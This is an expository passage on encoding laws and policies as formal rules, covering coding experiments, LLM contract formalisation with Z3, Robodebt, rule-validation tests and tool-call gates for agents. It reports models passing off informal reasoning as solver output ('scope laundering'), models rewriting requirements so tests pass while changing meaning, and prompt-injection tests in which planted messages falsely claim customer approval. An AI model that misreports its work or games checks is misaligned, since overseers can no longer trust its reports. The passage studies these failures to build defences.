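Even a law as simple as a speed limit can need interpretation before it can be written as code. Practical Ethics' *Strict-ish liability* describes an American experiment in which 52 programmers each wrote a program to issue speeding tickets from the recorded speeds of one car on an hour-long commute. The results ranged from no tickets to one for every sensor reading above the limit. The programmers had to decide whether a long stretch of speeding is one offence or many, which hardly matters to a police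 officer with a speed gun. If a sensor takes a reading every second, ten minutes above the limit could mean one ticket or 600. They also had to decide whether to allow a margin. The car sometimes went over the limit on hills even with its cruise control set exactly to the limit.

According to Ars Technica's *Four academics conduct an "experiment in the law as algorithm"* (2013), one group of programmers had to implement "the letter of the law", while others received a detailed written specification that a computer scientist and an attorney had reviewed. The researchers concluded that programs can vary widely unless the authorities take precautions such as writing a specification and testing the software rigorously. Such a specification makes programs agree because someone has already answered the open questions, but this agreement doesn't show that those answers were right.

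Witt and colleagues ran a smaller and more detailed experiment in which three legally trained research assistants encoded sections of the Australian Copyright Act in a language based on defeasible deontic logic. "Defeasible" means that one rule can override another, and "deontic" means that the logic has operators for obligations, permissions and prohibitions. In the first week, the assistants worked separately on the exceptions that permit fair use of a work for purposes such as research, criticism and news reporting. They then met for two hours to agree on a list of basic terms, which correspond to predicates, and in the second week they separately encoded other sections.

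Witt and colleagues measured the similarity of two coders by dividing the number of terms or rules they shared by the average number in their two files. They measured it once on the files as submitted and again after tidying up differences in names, tenses and formatting. The averages over the three pairs of coders were:

| | Week 1 | Week 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Terms, as submitted | 4.3% | 57.6% |
| Terms, after tidying | 39.6% | 84.9% |
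| Rules, as submitted | 0% | 1.0% |
| Rules, after tidying | 16.9% | 38.7% |

Much of the initial disagreement was therefore only about names, but most of the rules still differed even with an agreed vocabulary and tidied files. The numbers are tentative, since there were only three coders and they encoded different sections each week. The measure also exaggerates disagreement about meaning because it compares the text of rules, so "if A or B, then C" doesn't match the equivalent pair "if A, then C" and "if B, then C". It can also miss disagreement, because two coders may use the same term to mean different things.

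Some of the differences clearly change the result. Under the Act, a decision-maker judging whether copying for research or study is fair "shall" have regard to a list of matters, such as the effect on the market for the work. Two coders wrote these as obligations. The third wrote them as plain conclusions, so the program infers that anyone judging fairness has considered every matter on the list. A decision-maker who ignored the effect on the market would therefore break a rule only in the first two versions.

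Another difference looks harmless. The Act gives copyright owners control over certain commercial rentals of a work "other than a computer program". One coder put the exclusion into the rule as a condition:

Work ∧ ¬ComputerProgram ⇒ RentalRight

Another wrote a general rule r, an exception s, and a statement that the exception is stronger:

r: Work ⇒ RentalRight
s: ComputerProgram ⇒ ¬RentalRight
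s > r

Witt and colleagues treat both versions as technically valid, but under the logic's definitions they give different results when nobody has recorded whether the work is a computer program. The first version doesn't grant the right, because it requires proof that the work isn't a program, while the second grants it unless someone establishes that the work is one. Choosing between a prohibition and a precondition in an agent's gate has the same effect, and there too the coder may not notice having made a choice.

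The coders marked vague terms with an asterisk and a note that a person should interpret them in the light of court decisions. But the asterisk is inside a description written for human readers, so the program still requires a plain true or false. Witt and colleagues agree that coders need something more robust. They also explain that the coders couldn't ask a court which version was right, because Australian courts rule only on actual disputes about rights and duties. No one can therefore get an authoritative answer before the software is in use.

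Teams struggle to agree on what a law means even where it is settled. The bankruptcy excerpt that Escher and colleagues used also covers debts from fraud and debts for child support or alimony. All courts treat the three kinds of debt separately, so a correct program has to advise a debtor on each one. Only two of the 15 programs did, one from a team with a law student and one from a team without. Several teams concluded that people could escape a fraud debt by enrolling in school. Others thought anyone who had ever paid child support could not file for bankruptcy.

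The law students generally understood the provision, but the code often didn't reflect their understanding. They passed it on as outlines or flowcharts, and one flowchart ended as soon as a debtor reported a fraud debt, skipping the questions about the other two kinds. In the one successful mixed team, the partners kept going back over the law and the code together until the law student was writing instructions using "if" and "else if".

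The participants were mostly unaware of their mistakes. Of the 19 computer scientists, 16 would have put their program on a public advice website and 15 would have let court clerks use it to decide cases. Four of the six law students accepted use on the website, but none accepted use by the clerks. The participants were students and recent graduates who had less than five hours for the task, so an experienced company would probably do better. Still, the experiment is evidence that vague laws are not the only cause of bad legal software.

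### Contract inferences under strict logic

Wang and colleagues studied what happens when language models formalise real contracts and a solver reasons only from the resulting formulas. They started from ContractNLI, a dataset built from 607 confidentiality agreements. Each example pairs a passage from a contract, the premise P, with a statement about it, the hypothesis H. The original labels record whether a reader would judge that the hypothesis follows from the contract, conflicts with it, or does neither.

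Wang and colleagues relabelled part of the dataset by a stricter standard:

- Entailment: P ∧ ¬H is impossible.
- Contradiction: P ∧ H is impossible.
- Neutral: everything else, including hypotheses that follow only with an extra assumption.

Relabelling changed 109 labels, including 71 that moved from entailment to neutral and 18 from contradiction to neutral. Only 18 moved from neutral to another label. One neutral example is the clause about using information "solely for the purpose for which it was disclosed", which doesn't entail a ban on using it for purposes outside the agreement unless the agreement states the purpose. The paper reports 400 relabelled examples, but its label totals add up to 500, so the exact share that changed is uncertain.

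The strict labels are also open to dispute, because even people trained to apply strict logic can disagree about how much a sentence already contains. Two annotators agreed on 81.0% of the examples, and a logician settled the rest. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.627. Most disagreements were about whether an example was entailment or neutral. One contract covers all information "regardless of the way or form in which it is disclosed". Wang and colleagues label as neutral the statement that confidential information may include spoken information, because the contract doesn't establish that speech is a form of disclosure. Many lawyers would find that assumption too obvious to state.

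Wang and colleagues then enlarged the set to 610 examples by rewriting some of the neutral hypotheses so that they no longer needed the missing assumption. They tested five models in four ways. With the simple prompt, a model read the guidelines and the contract text and chose a label. With the structured prompt, it received the instructions for formal reasoning but still answered directly. In the other two conditions, the model first translated the text into logic. Either the same model then classified the example from the formulas, or the Z3 solver did. The accuracy scores were:

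| Model | Simple prompt | Structured prompt | Model reasons over formulas | Z3 on the same formulas | Unusable Z3 code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 63.1% | 53.2% | 83.0% | 74.5% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 68.4% | 62.2% | 64.2% | 45.3% | 23.6% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 66.0% | 58.8% | 65.3% | 60.3% | 6.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 65.1% | 61.5% | 69.1% | 48.3% | 15.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 55.9% | 40.0% | 58.6% | 42.1% | 28.7% |

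Every model scored higher when it reasoned over the formulas itself than when Z3 did. For DeepSeek and Llama, Z3 scored below the 48% that always choosing the most common label would achieve. Much of the difference comes from programming rather than logic. The models had to write Python code for Z3, and code that still didn't work after three rounds of repair produced no valid answer. For DeepSeek, GPT-OSS and Llama, the share of unusable code is larger than the gap between the two methods.

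The published numbers for Claude are inconsistent. An accuracy of 74.5% with Z3 means that 25.5% of the answers were wrong, but the breakdown by type of error accounts for only 12%. If the breakdown is right, Z3 did better than Claude's own reasoning. So Claude's 8.5-point gap is uncertain. It would otherwise seem to be the best evidence that a model reasons better over formulas than a solver does, because Claude produced no unusable code.

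With the simple prompt, Claude labelled 20.3% of all examples as entailment when they were neutral. That share fell to 8.9% when Claude reasoned over formulas and to 3.9% with Z3. Z3 also made fewer of these errors than the model did for DeepSeek, Qwen and Llama, but not for GPT-OSS. In a system that approves claims, this error is a false approval. Z3's typical error is to label an entailment as neutral because the formulas lack an assumption that the conclusion needs. A company that cares mainly about avoiding false approvals could reasonably prefer Z3 even where its overall accuracy is lower.

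Part of the difficulty comes from the design of the test. Annotators had to ignore legal background and common business practice, while the models were prompted to write down the assumptions usual in a contract. Models sometimes added far too much. One model was given a single sentence requiring the parties to return materials on request, and it produced extra formulas about permissions and about duties that continue after the contract ends. Z3 then reasoned correctly from premises that weren't in the contract.

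Wang and colleagues use the term **scope laundering** for a different failure, in which a model told to classify an example by running the solver instead reasons informally and presents its answer as the solver's result. For example, the model gave "entailment" as the result when running Z3 on the formulas gave "neutral". The rate ranged from 15.3% for GPT-OSS to 52.5% for Qwen. Excluding the invalid inputs lowers Qwen's rate to 28.6%.

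A model can give a correct answer that doesn't follow from the formulas presented with it. If the formulas omit an obvious assumption, the model may fill it in and reach the right label where the Z3 solver can't. A reviewer who checks those formulas will then be checking something that didn't produce the decision. To prevent this, the host program should run the solver itself and record its output, and nobody should accept a model's report that a proof succeeded.

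The reverse was rare. In 0.7% of cases for GPT-OSS and 4.4% for Claude, Z3 correctly identified an entailment or contradiction that the model missed because it overlooked a constraint in its own formulas.

Wang and colleagues suggest using the solver's "neutral" results to decide what to ask a lawyer. When a conclusion doesn't follow, software would look for the smallest set of extra assumptions that would change the result and show the lawyer only those. For the clause about disclosure, the question would be whether the agreement states the purpose. The lawyer could answer that quickly without reviewing the whole contract or its formulas. They haven't tested this method yet. It would find only the assumptions that block a conclusion, so an exception that nobody has written down, such as the court order, could still go unnoticed when the solver returns "entailment".

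### Colorado and Robodebt

Two public scandals show the harm that encoding errors can cause at scale. In both, ordinary software with no language model applied the wrong rules it had been given.

Colorado introduced an automated public benefits system in the mid-2000s. Citron reports that state programmers translated benefits policy into "decision tables" and that a private company, EDS, built the engine that applied them. The programmers put more than 900 incorrect rules into the system, according to Citron as cited in *What happens when an algorithm cuts your health care* (2018), and pregnant women lost Medicaid coverage as a result. The system also asked applicants for food assistance whether they were "beggars", a word that Escher and colleagues say appears in no relevant law or official guidance.

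A consultants' review that Citron cites blamed the incorrect rules partly on programmers who had misinterpreted the policy. Citron doesn't find this surprising, since few people know both software and benefits law, and the law is intricate. Federal rules limited unemployed adults without children to three months of food stamps, with six exceptions that refer to further exceptions, which refer to others. A programmer might be tempted to encode the three-month limit and leave out the rest. Unlike "undue hardship", most of these rules have a correct formal translation, but writing and checking it takes someone who knows the policy well.

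Some of the errors were outside the decision tables. For two years, the Colorado system's website directed people who needed emergency help to a telephone menu with nine options, none of which covered food stamps or Medicaid. In Florida in 2005, the online application had no option for a relative applying on a child's behalf, although state law allowed it, and caseworkers couldn't override the form. A reviewer could have compared every formal rule with the law and missed both problems, because the system never applied the rules to these applicants.

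Australia's Robodebt scheme was meant to recover overpaid welfare benefits. Entitlement depended on a person's earnings in each fortnight, but the scheme took annual income from tax records and spread it evenly over the year. According to ANU Reporter's *Income averaging key source of mistaken robodebt debts*, the scheme then calculated a debt from the difference between this average and the income the person had reported while on benefits.

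Suppose a student earns $1,000 in each of 13 fortnights, then stops working and claims benefits for the other 13, correctly reporting no income. The tax record shows $13,000, which averages $500 a fortnight over the whole year. The scheme would conclude that the student had hidden $500 in every fortnight on benefits. In effect, it replaced

Income(person, fortnight)

with

AnnualIncome(person) / 26

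and the two are equal in every fortnight only for someone with perfectly steady earnings. Students and casual workers rarely have them.

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) traced the scheme from a pilot in April 2015 to November 2019, when the government stopped using averages as the sole basis for debts. By then the scheme had raised $1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, according to Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds robodebt scheme cruel and crude*. Witt and colleagues value the class action settlement at more than $1.8 billion.

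LSJ, an Australian legal magazine, explains that officials had to be satisfied that a person was overpaid in a particular fortnight, which an annual average cannot establish. Vague language was therefore not the problem here. Witt and colleagues describe the legal errors as inadvertent, but Escher and colleagues cite assessments that attribute the design to a wish to be "tough on welfare" and save money. Officials had previously used averaging only rarely, and usually with the recipient's agreement. The scheme made it the default and left recipients to prove that they owed nothing.

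Robodebt also shows the danger of filling in a missing fact. The data often lacked fortnightly income, and the designers substituted an estimate where the program should have stopped and prompted for the figure. The formula was simple enough for an outsider to spot the error, and the social policy scholar Peter Whiteford publicly warned about it in 2017. The Royal Commission later recommended that agencies make the business rules and algorithms behind automated decisions available for independent experts to examine.

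## Testing whether the rules say what the policy says

A solver can prove that a refusal follows from the rules, but not that the rules match the policy, because a proof relates formulas to other formulas and the policy is in English. The solver could compare a new formula with one already known to express the policy correctly, but an engineer who had the correct formula could use it and wouldn't need the new one.

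Examining the rules on their own reveals little about whether they match the policy. Hall and Eiers (2026), in *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements*, took 64 safety requirements for a hemodialysis machine, which cleans the blood of patients with failed kidneys, and wrote a plausible defect into each, one at a time. For example, one requirement tells the software to disconnect the filter and sound an alarm when the dialysis fluid falls below 33°C, and the altered version required the opposite. The solver found no contradiction in any of the 64 altered specifications. When it compared each altered requirement with the original, it found a difference in 63 cases, but a company formalising its policy for the first time has no correct original to compare against.

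Researchers have therefore developed tests that look for indirect signs of a mistranslation.

### The round trip

In *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair* (Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett, 2026), a model translates a rule from English into a formula, translates the formula back into English, and then translates that English into a second formula. A solver checks whether the two formulas are equivalent.

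Suppose the policy allows cancellation "within 24 hours" of booking and the model writes hours ≤ 24. If the back-translation is "24 hours or less after booking", the second formula will probably also be hours ≤ 24, and the rule passes. If the back-translation is "less than 24 hours after booking", the second formula becomes hours < 24. The solver then reports that the two formulas differ for a booking made exactly 24 hours ago.

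Amrollahi and colleagues tested this on 150 rules from the Texas Transportation Code and 77 from the Texas Parks and Wildlife Code, with a fixed vocabulary of predicates for each code. When a rule failed, a model identified the first of the three translations to go wrong and repaired it, for up to three rounds. They also measured "drift" by having an older, much smaller language model compare each original rule with its back-translation. A rule counted as drifting if that model labelled the two texts contradictory or unrelated.

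| Rules and model | Passed at first | Passed after repair | Drift in passing rules | Drift in failing rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic, Claude Opus 4.6 | 44.7% | 85.3% | 9.4% | 13.6% |
| Traffic, GPT-5.2 | 61.3% | 82.7% | 13.7% | 34.6% |
| Wildlife, Claude Opus 4.6 | 62.3% | 85.7% | 24.2% | 45.5% |
| Wildlife, GPT-5.2 | 67.1% | 78.9% | 20.0% | 37.5% |

Failing rules drifted 1.4 to 2.5 times as often as passing ones. The drift measure is rough because the small model behind it sometimes relies on shared words and was not trained on legal text.

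One of the researchers also read 25 of Claude's formulas without knowing which had passed. Thirteen of the 14 that passed were faithful, as were eight of the 11 that failed, and the other four each had a detail wrong. A gap at least this large would appear about one time in five even if passing were unrelated to faithfulness, so this small check adds little support.

The eight faithful rules that failed are false alarms. These occur because a failure can come from any of the three translations, but only the first produces the rule that the company will use. Claude attributed more than half of the failures to the last translation.

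The opposite mistake, passing a wrong rule, is more serious. The solver compares the first formula with a second one derived from it, not with the original text. If the first translation drops a condition and the other two are perfect, both formulas lack that condition and the rule passes. Amrollahi and colleagues acknowledge this limitation.

In *FOL-Proof*, Clark and Katz (2026) gave several checkers correct formulas and copies with a single error, such as a reversed implication or a missing negation. One checker used a small open model with 7 billion parameters to translate each formula into English and back. On sentences from ProofWriter, a set of simple reasoning problems, this checker accepted 90% of the correct formulas but also 78% of the wrong ones. On longer sentences with seven to ten predicates, a majority vote of three small models rejected nearly everything, including 99% of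 the correct formulas.

Stronger models would cause fewer false alarms, but they would not necessarily find more wrong rules, because a perfect translator returns a wrong formula unchanged. The round trip mainly detects text that the model has trouble translating consistently. Such text is also more likely to have been mistranslated the first time, which would explain the link with drift.

In the Texas study, every repair method failed on 26 rules with at least one of the models. These rules tended to have exceptions, nested "and" and "or" conditions, or thresholds that depend on another value. Sometimes the vocabulary lacked a predicate they needed. Company policies have many such clauses. For example, an airline's free baggage allowance can depend on the customer's membership level.

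### Comparing the back-translation with the source

The back-translation is more useful when someone compares it directly with the policy. A manager who can't read logic can do this, because both texts are in English.

The back-translating model should not receive the policy, because it could repeat the policy instead of describing the formula. Amrollahi and colleagues run each translation as a separate call with no shared memory, so this model receives only the formula and the list of predicates.

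Take the email policy from Palumbo and colleagues, which blocks external messages that carry sensitive data and that untrusted input has influenced. Suppose the translation loses the condition about sensitive data:

```
Deny(a) :- ExternalSend(a), Tainted(a).
```

A model given only this rule might translate it into English as "Block every external message that untrusted input has influenced." A reader would notice that the condition about sensitive data is missing. A model that was also given the policy might add that condition to its translation, which would hide the rule's error from the reader.

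Even when the back-translator can't see the policy, predicate names give clues to it because they are written in English. Amrollahi and colleagues found that back-translations often repeat these names word for word. An airline rule that blocks cancellation while `cancellation_ineligible` is true will be translated as "Block ineligible cancellations", which matches the policy even if the code behind the predicate allows 48 hours instead of 24. The reviewer therefore also needs to see how the program evaluates each predicate.

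Palumbo and colleagues recommend checking a translated policy for both coverage, meaning that each relevant requirement has at least one rule, and faithfulness, meaning that the source justifies each rule. The faulty email rule passes the coverage check because the requirement has a rule, but it fails the faithfulness check because it blocks harmless messages that the policy allows.

An error in the other direction could pass both checks. Suppose the translation adds a condition, so that the rule blocks only messages with attachments. The policy forbids every message that this rule blocks, and the requirement still has a rule. To find the gap, the reviewer has to check whether the rules cover the whole requirement.

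### Formalising the same text several times

VERIMED, the system that Hall and Eiers built, looks for ambiguity in the source. It asks a model to formalise the same requirement five times, with enough randomness in the settings to produce different answers. For each pair of formulas A and B, the solver tests whether

A ∧ ¬B or B ∧ ¬A

is possible, given basic facts about the machine, such as that flow rates can't be negative. If either is possible, the formulas disagree, and the solver supplies a concrete situation on which they do.

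VERIMED flagged 12 of the 64 hemodialysis requirements. Two of them set how much air in the blood line triggers detection. The limit is 0.2 mL when the flow is "in the range of 0 to 200 mL/min" and 0.3 mL when it is "200 to 400 mL/min". The formulas disagreed about a flow of exactly 200 mL/min. An engineer can answer a question about that one value more easily than a general question about whether the requirement is clear.

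A round trip can miss this kind of ambiguity. Once the model has written flow ≤ 200, the formula has only one meaning, and the back-translation can state it precisely, as "up to and including 200". All 64 hemodialysis requirements passed a round trip. If Hall and Eiers ran that test on the original wording, as their examples suggest, it missed all 12 requirements that repeated formalisation flagged.

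Samples can disagree even when the text is unambiguous, because the model can make a random mistake or choose different variables for the same idea. For one flagged requirement, VERIMED only had to replace "put the machine in bypass" with "activate bypass mode" for the samples to agree. The original wording was probably clear enough to an engineer, and the new wording may only have helped the model choose the right variable.

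When a model formalises the same sentence several times, agreement between the versions is weaker evidence that they are right than disagreement is that something is wrong. Suppose a policy has 100 sentences. The model translates 85 correctly every time, makes random mistakes on five, and misreads ten in the same way every time. Repeated formalisation can flag the five with random mistakes, but the other 95 pass, including the ten that are misread. Translating each sentence 20 times instead of five doesn't help catch those ten.

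### Testing rules on concrete cases

Another approach is to run the rules on cases with a known answer. In *Instantiation-based Formalization of Logical Reasoning Tasks using Language Models and Logical Solvers* (2025), Raza and Milic-Frayling have a model write two examples for each condition, one that satisfies it and one that breaks it. The model translates both into formulas, and a solver checks that the rule permits the first and excludes the second.

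Their illustration comes from a law school admission test about technicians who repair radios, televisions and VCRs. One condition is that Stacy does not repair any type of machine that Yolanda repairs. A model might write

∃m ¬(Repairs(Stacy, m) ∧ Repairs(Yolanda, m))

which means that there is at least one type they don't both repair. The correct formula has ∀ ("for every") in place of ∃ ("there is"). In the example that should satisfy the condition, Stacy repairs radios and Yolanda repairs televisions, and both formulas permit it. In the example that should break it, both women repair televisions. The wrong formula permits this too, because they might not both repair radios, so the test finds the error.

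The method assumes that it is easier for a model to produce an example than to write a general formula. Raza and Milic-Frayling examined a sample of failed checks. Only the formula was wrong in 53% of them, only the example in 10%, and both in 23%. In the rest, the program was badly formed.

With GPT-4, 50 of the 230 law school questions met all the conditions. The system's answers matched the answer key on 47 of these, and Raza and Milic-Frayling found that the key was wrong on the other three. This is a strong result for an old model, although 50 correct answers out of 50 are compatible with a true error rate of about 6%. A correct multiple-choice answer also doesn't prove that every formula behind it is faithful. With the weaker GPT-3.5, none of the questions met all the conditions.

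GPT-3.5 also failed on some easier problems. In one case, it used a single predicate for "nice" and "kind", and neither example described someone who was nice but unkind. In another, it translated "Fiona is quiet" as "Fiona is not quiet" in both the rule and the example, so the two agreed.

The method also takes its list of conditions from the program the model wrote, so if the model leaves out a condition, nobody writes an example for it. For a company policy, a person should therefore write the test cases from the policy itself and include cases near the edges of each rule.

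### Replaying rules over recorded conversations

Companies that already run an agent can draw realistic test cases from its old transcripts. Yu and colleagues take conversations from an agent without a gate and keep those in which it completed the task. For each rule and each tool it applies to, they count how many of the agent's calls the rule would have blocked. A rule that blocks nearly every call in successful conversations is probably wrong. Replaying the calls requires no language model because the gate is deterministic.

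This test revealed the backwards telecom rule, which blocked payment requests when a bill was overdue. The rule would have refused 47 of the 49 payment requests in successful telecom conversations. About half of those conversations included a payment request.

The same rule also applied to the tool that restores a suspended phone line, where it blocked none of 44 calls. Yu and colleagues judge each combination of rule and tool separately, because deleting the whole rule would have removed a useful restriction on restoring lines.

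They flag a combination when at least 90% of its calls are refused. None of the final airline or retail rules reached that level. The highest refusal rate was five of six calls, for the airline's booking tool, mostly because the agent had made a second change after a single confirmation from the customer, and the gate requires a new confirmation for each change.

A strict but defensible rule can therefore produce a high refusal rate, while a bad rule that applies to few calls may barely raise it. Successful conversations can also contain calls that break the policy. Rules for rarely used tools are hard to test by replay. The agent never issued a compensation certificate in a successful conversation, so the replay provided no evidence about the rule that guards that tool.

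Replay also finds only the rules that refuse too much. A rule that allows too much looks harmless because it refuses so few calls. The retail rule that fails to protect a customer's stored address would pass this test. To find such gaps, a company needs examples of calls that the gate should refuse.

### Deriving the meaning from a grammar

Most methods that compare formulas use a language model to produce the comparison formula. Clark and Katz instead use the English Resource Grammar, a large set of grammatical rules that linguists wrote by hand. Their program, FOL-Proof, uses the grammar to derive the possible logical readings of a sentence and checks whether the model's formula is equivalent to one of them.

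For "Every student saw a teacher", it derives two readings:

∀x (Student(x) → ∃y (Teacher(y) ∧ Saw(x, y)))
∃y (Teacher(y) ∧ ∀x (Student(x) → Saw(x, y)))

Under the first formula, the students may have seen different teachers, while under the second they all saw the same one. FOL-Proof certifies a formula that matches either reading. It rejects a formula only after it has searched all the readings it can handle and found no match. It abstains if the search is incomplete or if it can't handle the sentence.

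On a test of 1,000 correct formulas and 1,000 altered ones, FOL-Proof made no mistakes, while the best language model acting as a judge was right 74% of the time. The language models tested were small, so a current frontier model would probably do better. The sentences were also much simpler than most policies. FOL-Proof needed a separate set of conventions for each benchmark, and Clark and Katz wrote these with a language model's help.

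FOL-Proof often has to abstain even on simple text. It accepted 78% of the correct ProofWriter formulas and abstained on the rest. Clark and Katz then allowed a reasoning program to answer a question only if FOL-Proof had certified every sentence involved. All the answers were correct, but the program answered only 25.5% of the ProofWriter questions. On two other benchmarks it answered 56.7% and 70.2%. FOL-Proof would probably abstain much more often on a policy full of long sentences and exceptions.

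A certificate also doesn't establish that the formula matches how people would understand the sentence. FOL-Proof accepted formulas that translate "Some A is not P" as "No A is P". In an airline's policy, "Some customer is not insured" could then become "No customer is insured". The grammar permits the second reading, but few speakers would intend it.

### Repairs that satisfy the test without preserving the policy

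Several of these systems return a failed test result to the model and ask for a correction. The model can sometimes pass the test by changing the rule's meaning.

After VERIMED flags a requirement, a model rewrites the English text until all five formulas agree. This worked for all 12 flagged requirements, but some of the rewrites changed the meaning. One requirement originally had a pump deliver an anticoagulant, which prevents blood clots, "at the set rate or set volume". The new version requires "exactly the set rate" and omits the volume. Another originally forbade starting the blood pump once someone had confirmed that the filter was empty. The new version also forbids keeping the pump running, so a pump that is already on would have to stop.

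Either change might be what the engineers want, but agreement among the new samples doesn't show whether it is, because they all come from the new text. VERIMED shows the rewritten requirement to a user for review. The user should compare it with the original, since the new version looks clear and complete on its own.

FOL-Proof can also help a model correct its formula. Clark and Katz tested this on 500 rejected formulas, allowing up to three attempts each. Asking the model only to try again led to a certificate in 4.8% of cases, and giving it a short description of the problem increased this to 22.8%. Showing it formulas that FOL-Proof would accept raised the rate to 62.6%, but the model could then copy one without working out which reading the author meant.

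In the Texas study, repair doesn't seem to have made a pass less meaningful. Across both codes and both models, many more rules passed after repair, but the share of passing rules that drifted stayed at 15.1%. The drift measure is too rough to exclude smaller changes in meaning.

### A misreading that every sample shares

The airline's basic economy rule, which wrongly refuses cabin upgrades, shows how the same mistake can survive most of these tests. For a call c to the tool `update_reservation_flights`, the rule should be

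BasicEconomy(c) ∧ ChangesFlights(c) → Refuse(c)

Suppose a model formalises the sentence "Basic economy flights cannot be modified" five times and always writes

BasicEconomy(c) → Refuse(c)

The two rules give different results for a customer who keeps the same flights and pays for a better cabin. A solver would find this case immediately if it had the correct formula, but it has only five copies of the wrong one. In the table below, the replay result comes from Yu and colleagues' data, and the other rows follow from how each test works.

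| Test | Result for the wrong rule |
|---|---|
| Five formalisations | All five are equivalent, so the rule passes. |
| Round trip | The back-translation is "Refuse every use of the flight-update tool for basic economy", which leads to the same formula. The rule passes. |
| One permitted and one forbidden case | The rule allows an economy customer to change flights and refuses a basic economy customer who asks for the same change. It passes. |
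| Replay | The full set of airline rules refuses 31 of 43 calls to this tool, or 72%. This is below the 90% limit, so the rule passes. |
| Grammar | At best, it confirms that nobody may modify a basic economy flight. It has no information about whether the tool also changes cabins. |
| Back-translation compared with the whole policy | A reader can find the error, but only by knowing that the tool changes cabins and remembering the clause that allows it. |

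A third test case, in which a basic economy customer changes only the cabin, would expose the mistake. But someone has to think of that case, and the people who wrote Yu and colleagues' reference rules missed it too. Comparing rules from different models or people therefore helps only to the extent that their mistakes differ.

The hemodialysis specification appears to contain a real example of a shared misreading. One requirement states that the conductivity of the dialysis fluid "must be within 12.5 to 16.0 mS/cm". Another requires the machine to bypass the filter when conductivity leaves the permitted range. An engineer would naturally read the range as a target and the bypass as the response when the machine misses it. The formal version assumes that conductivity is always within the range, so the condition for the bypass can never occur.

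Repeated formalisation didn't flag the range requirement, and both requirements passed the round trip. The solver found the problem when it tested whether each requirement added anything to the others. It reported the bypass requirement as redundant, because the range requirement had already ruled out the situation where the bypass would apply. Hall and Eiers treat this result as a reason for an engineer to look at the two requirements together. Deleting the redundant one would remove the machine's response to dangerous fluid.

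## Getting the facts of a case into the rules

Even a rule base that matches its policy needs the facts of each case. The airline's cancellation rule contains the predicate CoveredReason(r), but the customer writes "I broke my leg on Tuesday." A person or a program has to decide from that message whether the predicate is true or false. Experts can review the translation of a policy into rules once and reuse it, but each customer's message needs its own translation, usually with nobody checking it.

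*ATA* (Peer and Stabinger, 2025) describes a system for checking insurance claims. A language model translates the insurer's terms and conditions into formal rules in advance. For each claim, a smaller model lists the people and objects in the claimant's text, then works through the predicates one at a time to find which apply to them. "Alice is the sister of Bob" becomes is_sister(ALICE, BOB). A theorem prover then tests whether the rules and these facts prove that the insurance covers the claim.

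### A valid proof of a wrong result

Suppose a travel policy pays for a cancelled trip when a relative of the customer falls ill, and its definition of "relative" excludes cousins. The rule is

Relative(y, x) ∧ Sick(y) → Covered(x)

Alice writes that she cancelled because her cousin Ben, who is like a brother to her, is in hospital. The model enters Relative(Ben, Alice) and Sick(Ben), and the prover derives Covered(Alice). The rule is correct and the proof is valid, but the insurer pays a claim that the contract excludes. Rechecking the proof won't reveal the mistake, because the model made it when entering the facts. A reviewer has to compare those facts with Alice's letter.

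To reduce such errors, Peer and Stabinger give each predicate a written definition taken from the contract, so the model would process the letter with a definition that excludes cousins. An engineer could also put the exclusion in a rule and have the model record only Cousin(Ben, Alice), which leaves less for the model to interpret.

### Records and tool results

The safest facts come from database fields. A program can read the booking time from a reservation and subtract it from the current time without interpreting any language.

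Models make mistakes even with facts like these. Yu and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the whole conversation, had it review a sample of 160 calls that change data, and compared its verdicts with those of a deterministic checker. The two disagreed on 77 calls under the clauses that the checker encodes. In 30 of these, the model was wrong about a fact established by the tool results. Four times, for example, it ruled that a booking made 23 hours earlier had missed the 24-hour limit. Newer models probably make fewer such mistakes, but calculating the elapsed time in code would prevent errors like this one.

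Structured data can still mislead. A problem with price precision in the software that prepares facts for Sankar and colleagues' gate stopped 72 calls. An attacker may also be able to write to a trusted field. One of Yu and colleagues' banking rules allows payments to anyone in the account's transaction history, and they point out that an attacker could get into that history by sending the customer an unsolicited payment. Their tests don't cover this attack, because the benchmark's attackers can only edit text in existing records.

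### Why the agent's own statements don't count

An agent reads emails, files and web pages that strangers may have written. If one of these texts contains a false claim that the account holder has approved a transfer, the agent may report the approval as fact. If a gate relies on that report, anyone who can get text in front of the agent could satisfy the gate's rules.

This is why Yu and colleagues' gate ignores the agent's statements. Sankar and colleagues' gate relies on its database snapshot and a log of earlier events, and it also never uses free text in a tool's output as evidence. In a bank record, for example, the payee's account number would count as a fact, but a note attached to the payment would not. Yu and colleagues tested their gate with planted messages claiming that the customer had approved the change and that the payee was already known. The agent attempted the attacker's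 call in 61 of 144 runs, and the gate blocked it every time.

The restriction also excludes some true information. In one ordinary task, the user asks the agent to pay a bill stored in a text file. The recipient's account number appears only in that file, so the gate blocks the payment.

### Confirmations

A user's "yes" applies only to the question they were asked. Sankar and colleagues tie each confirmation to the exact action, its arguments, the state of the relevant records, and the details shown to the user. If a customer agrees to pay $50 for an upgrade and the agent submits $80, the confirmation doesn't match the charge. Each confirmation also works only once, so the agent can't use it to charge the customer again.

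Yu and colleagues' gate uses up a confirmation on the first attempt, even if that attempt fails. Yu and colleagues defend this rule because an agent that keeps retrying can drift away from what the user approved. That risk is real, but the rule can also block an action the user has approved. In one conversation, the customer confirmed a booking, the tool rejected the call because of a formatting error, and the gate blocked the agent's second call because it hadn't asked again. The agent only needed to ask for another "yes", but it apologised and transferred the customer to a human without making the booking.

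Recognising a confirmation in ordinary conversation is harder than matching it to an action. Sankar and colleagues used a separate model call in place of a confirmation screen, and it sometimes recorded consent incorrectly. In one case, the recorded approval left out the payment limit the user had set. Their proofs don't cover this step. A real screen with a button would avoid most of the problem, since the program wouldn't need to interpret a sentence.

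### Reading free text

Some facts exist only in what a person writes. A program can search the text for particular words, which always gives the same result but can easily miss the meaning. In Yu and colleagues' tests on AgentDojo, the gate treated most changes as requested if the user's messages contained a verb such as "update" or "pay". It refused a legitimate request to "add an event" because it contained none of the listed verbs. In another run, the gate allowed an unrelated calendar event that an attacker had planted because the user had asked the agent to send an email. The gate also accepted the numbers in a numbered list as file identifiers, and the agent deleted file 1, which the user had never mentioned.

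A language model would interpret "add an event" correctly, but it can misread a letter or give different answers for the same letter. A formal rule can't correct either mistake because it receives only the value the model produces.

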